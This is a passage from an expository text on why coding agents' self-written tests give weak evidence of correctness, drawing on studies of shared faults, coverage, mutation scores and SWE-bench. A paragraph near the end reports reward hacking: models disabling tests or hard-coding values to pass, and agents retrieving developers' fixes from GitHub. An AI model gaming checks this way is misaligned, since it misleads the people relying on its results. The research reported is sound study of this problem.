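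The result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment was too small, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

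Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because voting compares outputs and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part, did test for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger argument, partly because they had concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, later added that no experiment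 could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

In the reply, Knight and Leveson also argued that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who write the test data are likely to make it too. They cited a comparison by Shimeall and Leveson, who used eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind the shared failures.

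### Changing the model

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. The agents worked from the same specification, using 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

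Most of the shared failures seem to come from one mistake. Some of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which each program failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

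Ron and colleagues also traced a smaller group of failures to the specification, which was ambiguous about which of two equivalent angles to compare. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes matters at the limited precision the specification requires. The ambiguity remained even though Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove such problems before their own experiment.

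Voting still helped when the programs' failures were partly dependent. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs per million on average, compared with 387 for a single program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given, using programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures, and less than 30% if all five came from the same model. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall, since contest problems have precise statements with a single correct behaviour.

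*Who Verifies the Builder?* compared test writers on three small web-style services in which the researchers planted 46 faults. The agent that built the services, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote tests that detected 85% of the faults. The same model in a new conversation detected 91% when it worked only from the specification, and 95% once it could also study the code and strengthen its tests. GPT-5.5, given the same two steps, detected 85%, the same as the builder. The study used only these two models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at the task.

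However, the builder's programs were all correct, so there was no shared misreading to catch. The new conversation helped with cases that the builder had handled correctly but forgotten to test. It also revealed some ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one specification, such as whether a case-insensitive search should ignore case outside the basic English alphabet. Claude raised that question in four of five runs when it worked from the specification alone. Neither the builder nor GPT-5.5 ever raised it.

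### How much a passing suite should change the odds

Bayes' theorem shows what these detection rates mean for someone looking at a passing suite. Suppose that, before any testing, the probability that an agent's program is right is 0.80. This number is only an illustration. Suppose also that a right program always passes, and that the suite catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. Then

`P(right | pass) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − d))`

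If 800 of 1,000 programs are right, a suite that catches 25% of the 200 wrong ones stops 50. The other 150 pass along with the 800 right ones, so 800 of the 950 passing programs, or 84%, are right.

| Share of wrong programs caught | Wrong programs that still pass | Probability that a passing program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.80 |
| 14% (2026 study, continued conversation) | 172 | 0.82 |
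| 25% (2026 study, description alone) | 150 | 0.84 |
| 63% (2024 study, description and faulty code) | 74 | 0.92 |
| 69% (2024 study, description alone) | 62 | 0.93 |

If every wrong program comes with tests that share its mistake, the tests catch none of these programs, and the probability that a program is correct stays at 0.80 after it passes. At the rates in the 2026 study, a pass raises that probability only slightly. To raise it to 0.95, the tests would have to catch about 79% of the wrong programs.

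The 2026 figures are probably too pessimistic for a program that a model has just written, because the study kept only faults that were hard to detect. The 2024 rates, which come from faults chosen at random, may be closer, although the models were older. But after an agent has run some tests and fixed the obvious failures, the remaining faults will tend to be harder to detect, so the 2026 figures may be more realistic for its finished work.

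By the same arithmetic, more tests from the same source may add nothing. Suppose a program passes a suite that catches 25% of wrong programs, and the agent then writes a second suite that also catches 25%. If both suites catch the same wrong programs, passing the second leaves the probability that the program is correct at 0.84. If the suites miss faults independently, together they catch about 44% of wrong programs, and passing both raises the probability to 0.88.

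All of this assumes that correct programs pass. That is reasonable if the agent writes the code and tests from the same reading, since a correct reading should produce correct tests, but less so if the suite contains fault-enforcing tests from earlier work. If 50% of correct programs and 86% of wrong ones passed such a suite, a pass would lower the probability that the program is correct from 0.80 to 0.70.

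## Tests that cannot tell the right program from the wrong one

A test can have a correct expected value and still give no evidence that the program works. For example, the backwards function passes the check that a member who is zero days late owes 0, because twice zero is zero. In the study of faults injected into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, tests that passed on both the faulty and the correct code were the largest group in all three projects.

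### Discrimination

A test discriminates between two programs if it passes on one and fails on the other. It is evidence for a claim about a program only if it would fail if the claim were false. The agent's function does not exempt members, yet it passes the zero-day test, so passing that test is no evidence that a function exempts members. The test would still catch other mistakes, such as adding a flat charge of 1 to every loan. Whether a test is informative therefore depends on which mistakes someone wants to rule out.

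One common reason a test fails to tell the right program from the wrong one is coincidental correctness, where a program runs its faulty code and still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) uses a model in which a test exposes a fault only if the test reaches the faulty code, the fault puts the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state affects the output. The zero-day test misses the fault at the last step, because the reversed condition sends the member to the wrong line of the function but both lines return 0. The paper found coincidental correctness at every level of testing, and more of it in high-level tests than in low-level ones. It also points out that an unrelated change to the code can later expose the hidden fault.

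### The Zstandard experiment

Luu's experiment with Zstandard (Zstd) shows how current agents come to write tests like this. The agent was Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol and writing Rust code. One of the 26 prompt conditions gave no instructions about testing, and the others added a line such as "Use property-based testing", "Use Lean 4" or "Make no mistakes". Four more conditions gave the agent a skill, a file of instructions it can open while it works. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting, about 4,800 runs in all, and counted how many programs passed all of his hidden tests.

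No condition did much better than the rest, and the one with no testing instructions scored above average. Agents told to write tests before code did poorly. When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort and 25% more at the higher setting, but their programs were no more correct. The extra tests did little to cover the risky parts of the format.

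Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and he published the results quickly, without fully explaining his method. His descriptions of individual tests are more useful here than the scores, because anyone can check his reasoning.

### Inputs that hide the fault

*RFC 8878* (2021), which specifies the Zstd format, requires a decompressor to read certain streams of bits backwards, although the compressor writes them forwards. Agents often forgot to reverse the order in the programs they tested with palindromes, which read the same in both directions.

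A smaller version of the fault uses decimal digits. Suppose a format stores a number with its last digit first, so that 372 becomes the list 2, 7, 3. A program that reads the number back should start at the end of the list, but this one starts at the beginning:

```python
def read_number(digits):
    total = 0
    for d in digits:        # should be reversed(digits)
        total = 10 * total + d
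    return total
```

| Stored digits | Correct answer | Answer from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 555 | 555 |
| 2, 7, 2 | 272 | 272 |
| 2, 7, 3 | 372 | 273 |

A test that expects 272 from the list 2, 7, 2 is correct and runs every line of the function, including the wrong one, but it still passes because the list is a palindrome. Only 100 of the 1,000 possible lists of three digits are palindromes, so a list chosen at random would expose the fault nine times in ten. A random list of six digits would expose it 999 times in 1,000. The agents probably chose short, regular inputs because the right answers are easy to work out, and such inputs are often symmetrical.

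Warning the agents did not solve this. Luu wrote one of the four skills himself, telling agents to list likely mistakes and other plausible readings of the specification, then devise checks whose results would differ between those readings, preferably with asymmetric examples. Agents with this skill had the highest overall score and correctly identified bit order as a risk, but they did no better on the hidden tests of bit order. In one run, the agent flagged the risk, derived the behaviour independently and audited its code, but then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so could not reveal a reversal.

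The jump table also caused trouble. Zstd can split part of its data into four streams, and the jump table gives the lengths of the first three so the decompressor can find where each stream starts. Some agents tested this with four identical streams. Suppose a faulty decompressor reads only the first length and assumes that the other streams are equally long. If all four streams are 50 bytes long, it correctly looks for them at positions 0, 50, 100 and 150. If the lengths are 40, 55, 62 and 43, the streams start at 0, 40, 95 and 157, but the faulty program looks at 0, 40, 80 and 120. A program that returned the streams in the wrong order would also pass a test with identical streams.

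Testing at a boundary, which is usually good practice, can fail in the same way. When a block of Zstd data contains many sequences (instructions for copying data), the format stores their number in two bytes. The decompressor calculates it as `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, which is `byte1 + 256 × byte2 + 32,512` in decimal. Many agents wrote `|` instead of the last plus sign. This operator, called bitwise or, works on binary numbers and gives a 1 in each place where either number has a 1. It matches addition only if the numbers never have a 1 in the same place.

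The smallest number this form can express is 32,512, when both bytes are 0. A careful tester would probably try it first, and the faulty formula gets it right. The two formulas first disagree when `byte2` is 1 and `byte1` is 0. The answer should be 32,768, but the faulty formula gives 32,512. Of the 256 possible values of `byte2`, 0 and 128 are the only ones for which the mistake doesn't show.

Random inputs would catch all of these faults, but only if they are valid. Agents told to use fuzzing (testing with randomized inputs) mostly sent the program random bytes. Random bytes are almost never valid Zstd data, so correct and faulty decompressors would both reject them and pass the test. In 10 of 160 runs, the agents generated random inputs with the right structure, and about half of those 10 runs found real bugs. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with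 the palindrome calculation.

### Round trips and second implementations

A round-trip test compresses data, decompresses the result and checks that it matches the original. Such tests are popular because nobody has to work out an expected value, and Luu often asks agents for them. But round-trip tests miss any fault in the compressor that a matching fault in the decompressor cancels. The number 372 in the digit format is an example.

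| Encoder | Decoder | Stored digits | Number read back | Round-trip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 2, 7, 3 | 372 | passes |
| correct | faulty | 2, 7, 3 | 273 | fails |
| faulty | correct | 3, 7, 2 | 273 | fails |
| faulty | faulty | 3, 7, 2 | 372 | passes |

Better inputs do not help here. Let *E* be the correct encoder, *D* the correct decoder and *R* the operation of reversing a list. The faulty encoder computes `R(E(x))`, and the faulty decoder computes `D(R(y))`. Together they give

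`D(R(R(E(x)))) = D(E(x)) = x`

because reversing a list twice restores it. This holds for every *x*, so no round-trip test can detect the pair of faults, however many numbers it tries. The same argument works for any reversible mistake that the decoder undoes. An agent that forgets the order of the bits when compressing may well forget it when decompressing too, and Luu reports agents making the mistake in both directions. The program would work perfectly until somebody gave it a file from another program.

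To detect matching faults, a test needs encoded data from another source. The RFC Editor's document has a short example that encodes the symbols 0, 1, 4 and 5 as the two bytes `00010000 00001101`. But the example swaps the codes that the document's table assigns to 4 and 5, so a decoder that follows the table reads the bytes as 0, 1, 5, 4. If an agent copied this example into its tests, a correct decoder would fail.

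Differential testing compares the outputs of two implementations, so it also needs no expected values. In Luu's experiment, agents told to use it did something similar in 135 of 160 runs, but none wrote two complete implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both versions. Such a test is close to comparing a program with itself, which any program passes. The repeat of the anti-missile experiment found that even agents from different companies share some mistakes, but their programs at least sometimes disagree.

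### Tests that also pass before the change

Agents often run tests to find out whether a change worked, which means comparing the code before and after the change. A test that passes on both versions gives no evidence that the change did anything.

Suppose a librarian complains that the system charges members. The agent decides that the cap calculation looks suspicious, replaces `min(2 * days, 20)` with an equivalent `if` statement, and reruns its four tests. They all still pass, and the system still charges members. The tests show that the rewrite did not change those four results. That would be the right evidence for tidying the code, but the librarian wanted the system to stop charging members.

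A test that fails before a change and passes after it shows that the change had some effect, but not that anyone needed it. If the agent made the function return 0 for a negative number of days, it could write a test that fails on the old code, which returns −2 for a member who is "−1 days late". But if the library's system never produces a negative number of days, the change is pointless. The overflow safeguard that an agent added after using Alloy was more clearly unnecessary, because no realistic input would have made the old code fail. If the agent had looked for one, it might have noticed that there was nothing to fix.

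In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often agents rely on checks that the original buggy code would also pass. They completed 643 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 real bug reports from 64 Python-ecosystem projects. Each time the agent ran a test or other check after its first edit, they saved the state of the code. They separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program and replayed each check on three versions of the program: the original, the agent's version at that moment, and the version with the developers' own fix.

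One example is a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. An agent edits the code, then checks that the function still returns a string. The check passes, but it would also have passed on the original code, because the bug did not affect the type of the result.

The study recorded 3,730 checks. In 797 of them the agent did not see a positive result. Another 370 were impossible to compare, for instance because the test needed a function that existed only in the agent's version, and 15 gave inconsistent results. The remaining 2,548 passed on the agent's version and ran properly on the other two.

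| Original code | Developers' fix | Xu and Wu's name for the check | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | gold-aligned bug-discriminating | 1,007 |
| fails | fails | candidate-specific | 370 |
| passes | passes | regression-only | 1,141 |
| passes | fails | misleading | 30 |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of the 2,548 checks. These checks passed on the buggy code, so they gave no information about whether the agent had fixed the bug.

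The checks in this 46% can still be useful. A careful programmer also reruns old tests to see if a repair has broken anything else, and those tests belong in the regression-only row. Such checks are more worrying when they are an agent's only evidence. In 23.8% of the runs where the researchers did not intervene, the agent submitted a change after one or more passing checks, none of which would have failed on the original code. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did this in 40.5% of runs on a subset of 20 tasks, compared with 18.9% for Sol on the same tasks.

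The 46.0% figure pools all the runs, including the two-thirds in which the agent received messages prompting it to consider what its checks showed. These messages seem to have improved the checks, so the share may be higher for an agent that doesn't receive them. But the study does not count anything the agent ran before its first edit, so an agent that reproduced the bug at the start and never repeated the test would get no credit.

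A change without good evidence can still be right. Xu and Wu tested how well statistical models could predict which runs would solve their tasks. Given one solved and one unsolved run, a model with only background information ranked the solved one higher about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding information about the agent's checks raised this to 69%. The checks are therefore a useful but far from decisive sign of success, and the analysis does not show that better checks cause better repairs.

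The study's standard is also too lenient toward tests with wrong expected values. Suppose the library's old code charged nobody, and the agent replaced it with the backwards function. The three tests that expect members to pay would fail on the old code, pass on the agent's code and fail on a correct version, so they would be candidate-specific. Xu and Wu count such tests as discriminating because they distinguish the agent's version from the original. Counting only checks that the developers' fix also passes lowers the discriminating share from 54.0% to 39.5%. That standard may be too strict, since a bug can have more than one good fix and some of the 370 tests probably depended on harmless details of the agent's version.

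### Full coverage

Developers rarely have a correct version of the program to compare with, so they judge a test suite by other measures, most commonly coverage. The four late-fee tests execute every line of the function and take both branches of its condition, so they have 100% line and branch coverage even though the function charges the wrong people.

Coverage measures only which code the tests run. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) examined how often tests would fail if the covered code behaved differently. They used the developers' own tests for 11 open-source Java projects. For every covered outcome of a decision in the code, such as a condition being true or false, they forced the program to take the other path and reran the relevant tests.

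Of 32,944 covered outcomes, 18.2% could be reversed without any test failing. Even among fully covered methods, 33.2% had at least one such outcome. In one method that describes a command-line option in words, the tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be reversed without a failure because the tests checked only that the description existed and began with a certain phrase.

Besides weak assertions like that one, poorly chosen inputs can also let faulty code pass. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a method that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. If a programmer mistakenly requires the first interval to end *at or before* the start of the second, instead of exactly *at* the start, both checks still pass. A third check with 0–10 and 15–20, which are apart, covers no new outcome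 but fails on the faulty method.

The researchers inspected 22 of the undetected changes by hand. In 11, the tests would have needed a different input to detect the change, as with the intervals and the palindromes. In two, the tests did not check a visible difference. Eight did not affect the relevant result, and one came from a quirk of the measurement. The sample took equal numbers from each project, so these proportions may not hold for all the undetected changes. Still, the 18.2% includes some changes that no test needs to catch.

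### A perfect mutation score

Mutation testing applies the same idea to many kinds of change. A tool creates altered versions of the program, called mutants, each with a small change, and runs the tests on each one. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Programmers generally regard it as a stricter measure than coverage, because a test that runs a line without checking the result counts toward coverage but kills few mutants.

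These are the obvious mutants of the library's faulty function, each with a test that kills it.

| Alteration | Test that fails | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not is_member` becomes `is_member` | member, 3 days | 6 | 0 |
| the condition is always true | member, 3 days | 6 | 0 |
| the condition is always false | non-member, 3 days | 0 | 6 |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | non-member, 3 days | 0 | 1 |
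| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | member, 3 days | 6 | 5 |
| `2` becomes `3` | member, 3 days | 6 | 9 |
| `min` becomes `max` | member, 3 days | 6 | 20 |
| `20` becomes `19` | member, 10 days | 20 | 19 |
| `20` becomes `21` | member, 11 days | 20 | 21 |

The tests kill all nine mutants, for a mutation score of 100%. The agent's test at 11 days, just past the cap, raises the score because the last mutant would survive without it.

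The first mutant in the table is the correct function, because removing `not` repairs the program. All four tests fail on it, and a mutation tool counts this as a success in the tests' score.

If the function and the tests had both been right, the score would also have been 100%. Mutation score measures how tightly the tests constrain the code's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. Like a test result, it depends only on the tests and the program, not on what the library is meant to do.

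A fault-revealing test cannot raise the score either. Mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the unaltered code, since otherwise a failure on a mutant could not be attributed to the mutation. A test asserting that a member pays 0 after three days would fail on the unaltered code, so the tool could not use it. For this reason, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, consider mutation testing inapplicable for finding bugs already in the code.

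They also tested when these measures are informative. They had 11 language models, some in two modes, write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. For each method, a model wrote one suite from the buggy version and another from the corrected version. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests revealed it.

When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). Mutation score had the same correlation with bug detection. Both measures are useful for choosing between models when a team trusts its current code and wants to catch future mistakes. They were much less useful for comparing suites from a single model, where the correlations were weak. The strong correlations also rest on only 13 points, one for each combination of model and mode.

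When the models saw the buggy code, the correlation between coverage and detection was weak in every comparison. An example from Zhao and colleagues helps explain why. A Java method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types of object. The buggy version reports that such texts are different. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" was not equal to "abc" stored as another type. The test runs the line with the bug, so it adds to the coverage, but it passes on the buggy code and would fail on a correct version.

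## Coding agents whose own checks pass on unsolved tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns single tests or single functions. In a whole repair task, an agent must also find the right file and work out what a bug report means before it can write a useful check. Researchers usually study this with SWE-bench, a benchmark of resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the developers' fix. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, including some from that fix, and counts the task as solved if they all pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness.

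### Passing among failures and failing among passes

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 3,000 repair attempts by three coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent tried every task under five policies on running code, from a ban to unlimited use. For failed tasks under unlimited use, the researchers checked whether any test or script the agent ran after its first edit had passed.

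| Agent | Failed cases | Cases with a check after the first edit | Cases where at least one check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84 | 80 | 65 (81% of 80) |
| Codex | 55 | 52 | 52 (100% of 52) |
| OpenCode | 172 | 90 | 10 (11% of 90) |

The weak model mostly failed without ever seeing a check pass, while the two commercial agents nearly always had some evidence of success. The counts are a little uncertain, because elsewhere the paper says Claude Code and Codex failed 58 and 48 tasks, respectively, both with and without running code. Claude Code's 84 covers all tasks except those it solved under both policies, so it may include a few it solved when it could run code.

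The 81% and 100% are the shares of failed tasks that had at least one passing check. They don't measure how often a task with a passing check is a failure, which is what someone looking at a passing check wants to know. When Codex could run code freely, it solved 148 of the 200 tasks and failed 52. All 52 failures had a passing check. If all 148 solved tasks had one too, 26% of the tasks with a passing check were failures. Lin and colleagues do not report how many solved tasks had one, and if some had none, the share was higher.

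Their counts also suggest that a single passing run was little evidence that the agent had solved the task. Among runs with a clear pass or failure, 73% of Claude Code's passed on tasks it solved, and 73% passed on tasks it failed. For Codex, the figures were 79% and 83%. These runs include checks on half-finished patches, so the last run before submission may be more informative. But many of the passing checks were probably irrelevant to the bug, since nearly half of the passing checks in Xu and Wu's study would also have passed on the original code.

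Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models and scored the patch at each stage with the hidden tests. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests. Even when the agent had run the right test file, 28% of the passing patches failed the hidden tests, presumably because the agent's copy lacked the tests that the developers added with their fix. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its first pass, but in mini-SWE-agent it submitted the patch unchanged in 80% to 87% of cases.

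The share was higher in a study of larger jobs. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. Nobody told the agents if a stage had failed its hidden tests. The agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing self-test, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. The pass rate for all stages was 50.4%, so a passing self-test was little evidence that a stage would pass the hidden tests. Of the stages that ended on a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests.

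Inherited faults explain part of this. If the library's agent then wrote reminder emails that quote the late fee, its tests of the emails could all pass even if every email gave the wrong amount. In the study, agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. In about 95% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The stages were much larger than a typical bug fix, with a median of 426 lines of source code in the developers' version, so the result probably overstates the problem for small repairs.

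*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines what was wrong with agents' checks on programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform under load. In 71 of 249 failed submissions (28.5%), the agent's program and the reference calculations it used as a check shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. Other submissions had tests that covered too few cases or were too general to verify the numbers, and many had several of these weaknesses.

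Outside Lin and colleagues' experiment, failed submissions also often follow passing checks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of ten models' failed first attempts followed a clean local run, ranging from 47% to 77% by model.

### Agents that rarely write tests

If an agent's own tests reveal so little, an agent that writes none might do just as well. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All six ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

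| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more tasks than Kimi, which nearly always wrote one. This comparison alone is weak evidence about whether writing tests helps, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, a stronger model may need fewer experiments to find the fault.

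Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompts for four of the models, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. In 93% of tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote a test file where it had written none before, but it solved 359 tasks under each prompt. Gemini solved 5 fewer than before, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these changes was statistically significant. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they told agents not to run tests and left out the software that the projects need to run. The share of tasks that Claude Code and Codex solved was on average only 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited runs.

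Chen and colleagues' agents could still run the projects' existing tests and try out code without saving it in a test file, so these results do not show that tests are useless. The results are also compatible with a real loss. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better, and the researchers say they have not established equal effectiveness. In the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. This hints that the tests had been helping, but the evidence is weak because the comparison selects tasks by what the agent did and each prompt had only one run per task.

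Memorization may be another reason that testing made so little difference, since a model that has memorized a fix would gain little from testing it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), all the frontier models the company examined could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint. Lin and colleagues looked for signs of memorization and found that the patches written with and without running code were identical in 24% of Claude Code's tasks and 1% of Codex's. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but a model could have memorized how a bug was fixed without memorizing the exact code.

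Many of the test files also contained little that could fail. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 of these print statements and 5 assertions per solved task. A print statement doesn't compare the value with an expected one, so the model has to judge the output from its own understanding of the bug report. Printing is useful for exploring unfamiliar code, but a model that has misread the report may not notice that the output is wrong.

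### Patches fitted to a generated test

Some repair systems use generated tests more formally, to choose between patches or to revise one until it passes. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits the evidence on such systems. One experiment it discusses, from *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), studied patches that pass a generated test but fail the hidden ones. For each of 449 tasks, the experiment used one existing tool to write a patch and another to write a test. The second tool was given the bug report and the old code, but not the patch.

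With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed their generated test, and 58 (33.0%) failed the hidden tests. These are percentages of the patches that passed their generated test, unlike the 81% and 100% from Lin and colleagues.

The generated tests were still useful. The paper reports that Claude's first patches solved 229 of 449 tasks, or 51% (the match with the other 229 seems to be a coincidence). If that is right, passing the generated test raised the probability that a patch was correct from 51% to 78%. The self-tests in *FeatureArc* were much less informative. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that the generated tests came from a separate step that never saw the patch. This separation also helped in the experiments on tests written before and after faulty code.

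Ahmed and colleagues then let the model revise the patches that had failed, or their tests, for up to 15 rounds. This turned 22 of Claude's 220 failures into passes, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. Among all passing patches, the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. The tasks that needed revision were probably harder, so the revision process may not have caused all 14 failures.

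In one task, Django, a web framework, displayed stored data as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, although the JSON data format requires double quotes. The generated test checked only this example, and its expected value was correct. The first patch failed the test. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and passed, but it showed the placeholder meant for empty values whenever the conversion failed. The developers' hidden test includes a value that cannot be converted and requires the page to display it unchanged, so the revised patch failed.

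Wu and colleagues argue that once a system has used a test's result to revise a patch, the test is no longer an unseen check on that patch, even if the system learned only whether the patch passed. Ahmed and colleagues withheld the text of the generated test from Claude during revision. Of the 18 patches that then began passing the generated test, 13 failed the hidden tests.

An agent can fail in these ways without cheating. Gaming a test means making it pass in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by disabling it, or by adding a line that returns 0 for exactly three days late because the test uses three days. Researchers call this reward hacking when it arises in training, and Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to disable tests instead of improving the code. The library agent's mistake is different, because it would have written the same function even if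 nobody had planned to test it. Keeping tests secret and protecting the test files can make gaming harder, but neither would correct a misreading. Telling gaming from a misreading can require a close look at the run. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, read agents' work for a 2025 study and excluded several runs in which the agent had found the developers' own fix on GitHub.

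### A crash caused by two file names

An agent can also misdiagnose the problem before it writes any code. The security company Trail of Bits described such a case in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025). A developer who suspected that someone had copied their code ran Vendetect, a tool that compares two code repositories for plagiarism, and it crashed. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself). It submitted a detailed bug report and a long pull request that rewrote the function without recursion.

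The tool's author reviewed the change and at first found the diagnosis plausible, since deep recursion can crash a Python program. The new code stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The author returned to the old code, reproduced the crash and found the cause within minutes. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name by default. Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, had reported an error. Vendetect displayed that error above a long technical trace, which made it look like a fault in the tool.

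The recursive function was already safe, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The rewrite was therefore unnecessary, as was the overflow safeguard that an agent added after using Alloy. Vendetect did need a clearer error message, which its author later added.

A check for the crash would have been misleading, even though it failed on the old code and passed on the new, because a program that does nothing also doesn't crash. The existing unit tests exposed the damage because they recorded what Vendetect was supposed to find and predated Claude's theory about the crash. But they could not show that the theory was wrong. To show that, the author had to reproduce the original problem, using knowledge of the tool that was not obvious from the code.

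### The hidden tests can be wrong too

All the failure rates from SWE-bench depend on its hidden tests being right. Those tests are also a specification, which developers usually wrote to check one particular fix, and they may reject a different fix that is just as good.

OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

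The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the full 500. But strong agents now solve most of the other tasks, so flawed tasks probably make up a much larger share of the ones they fail. Some of the Claude Code and Codex patches that passed the agents' own checks but were counted as failures may therefore have been correct, and the 81% and 100% may partly reflect faults in the benchmark.

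OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

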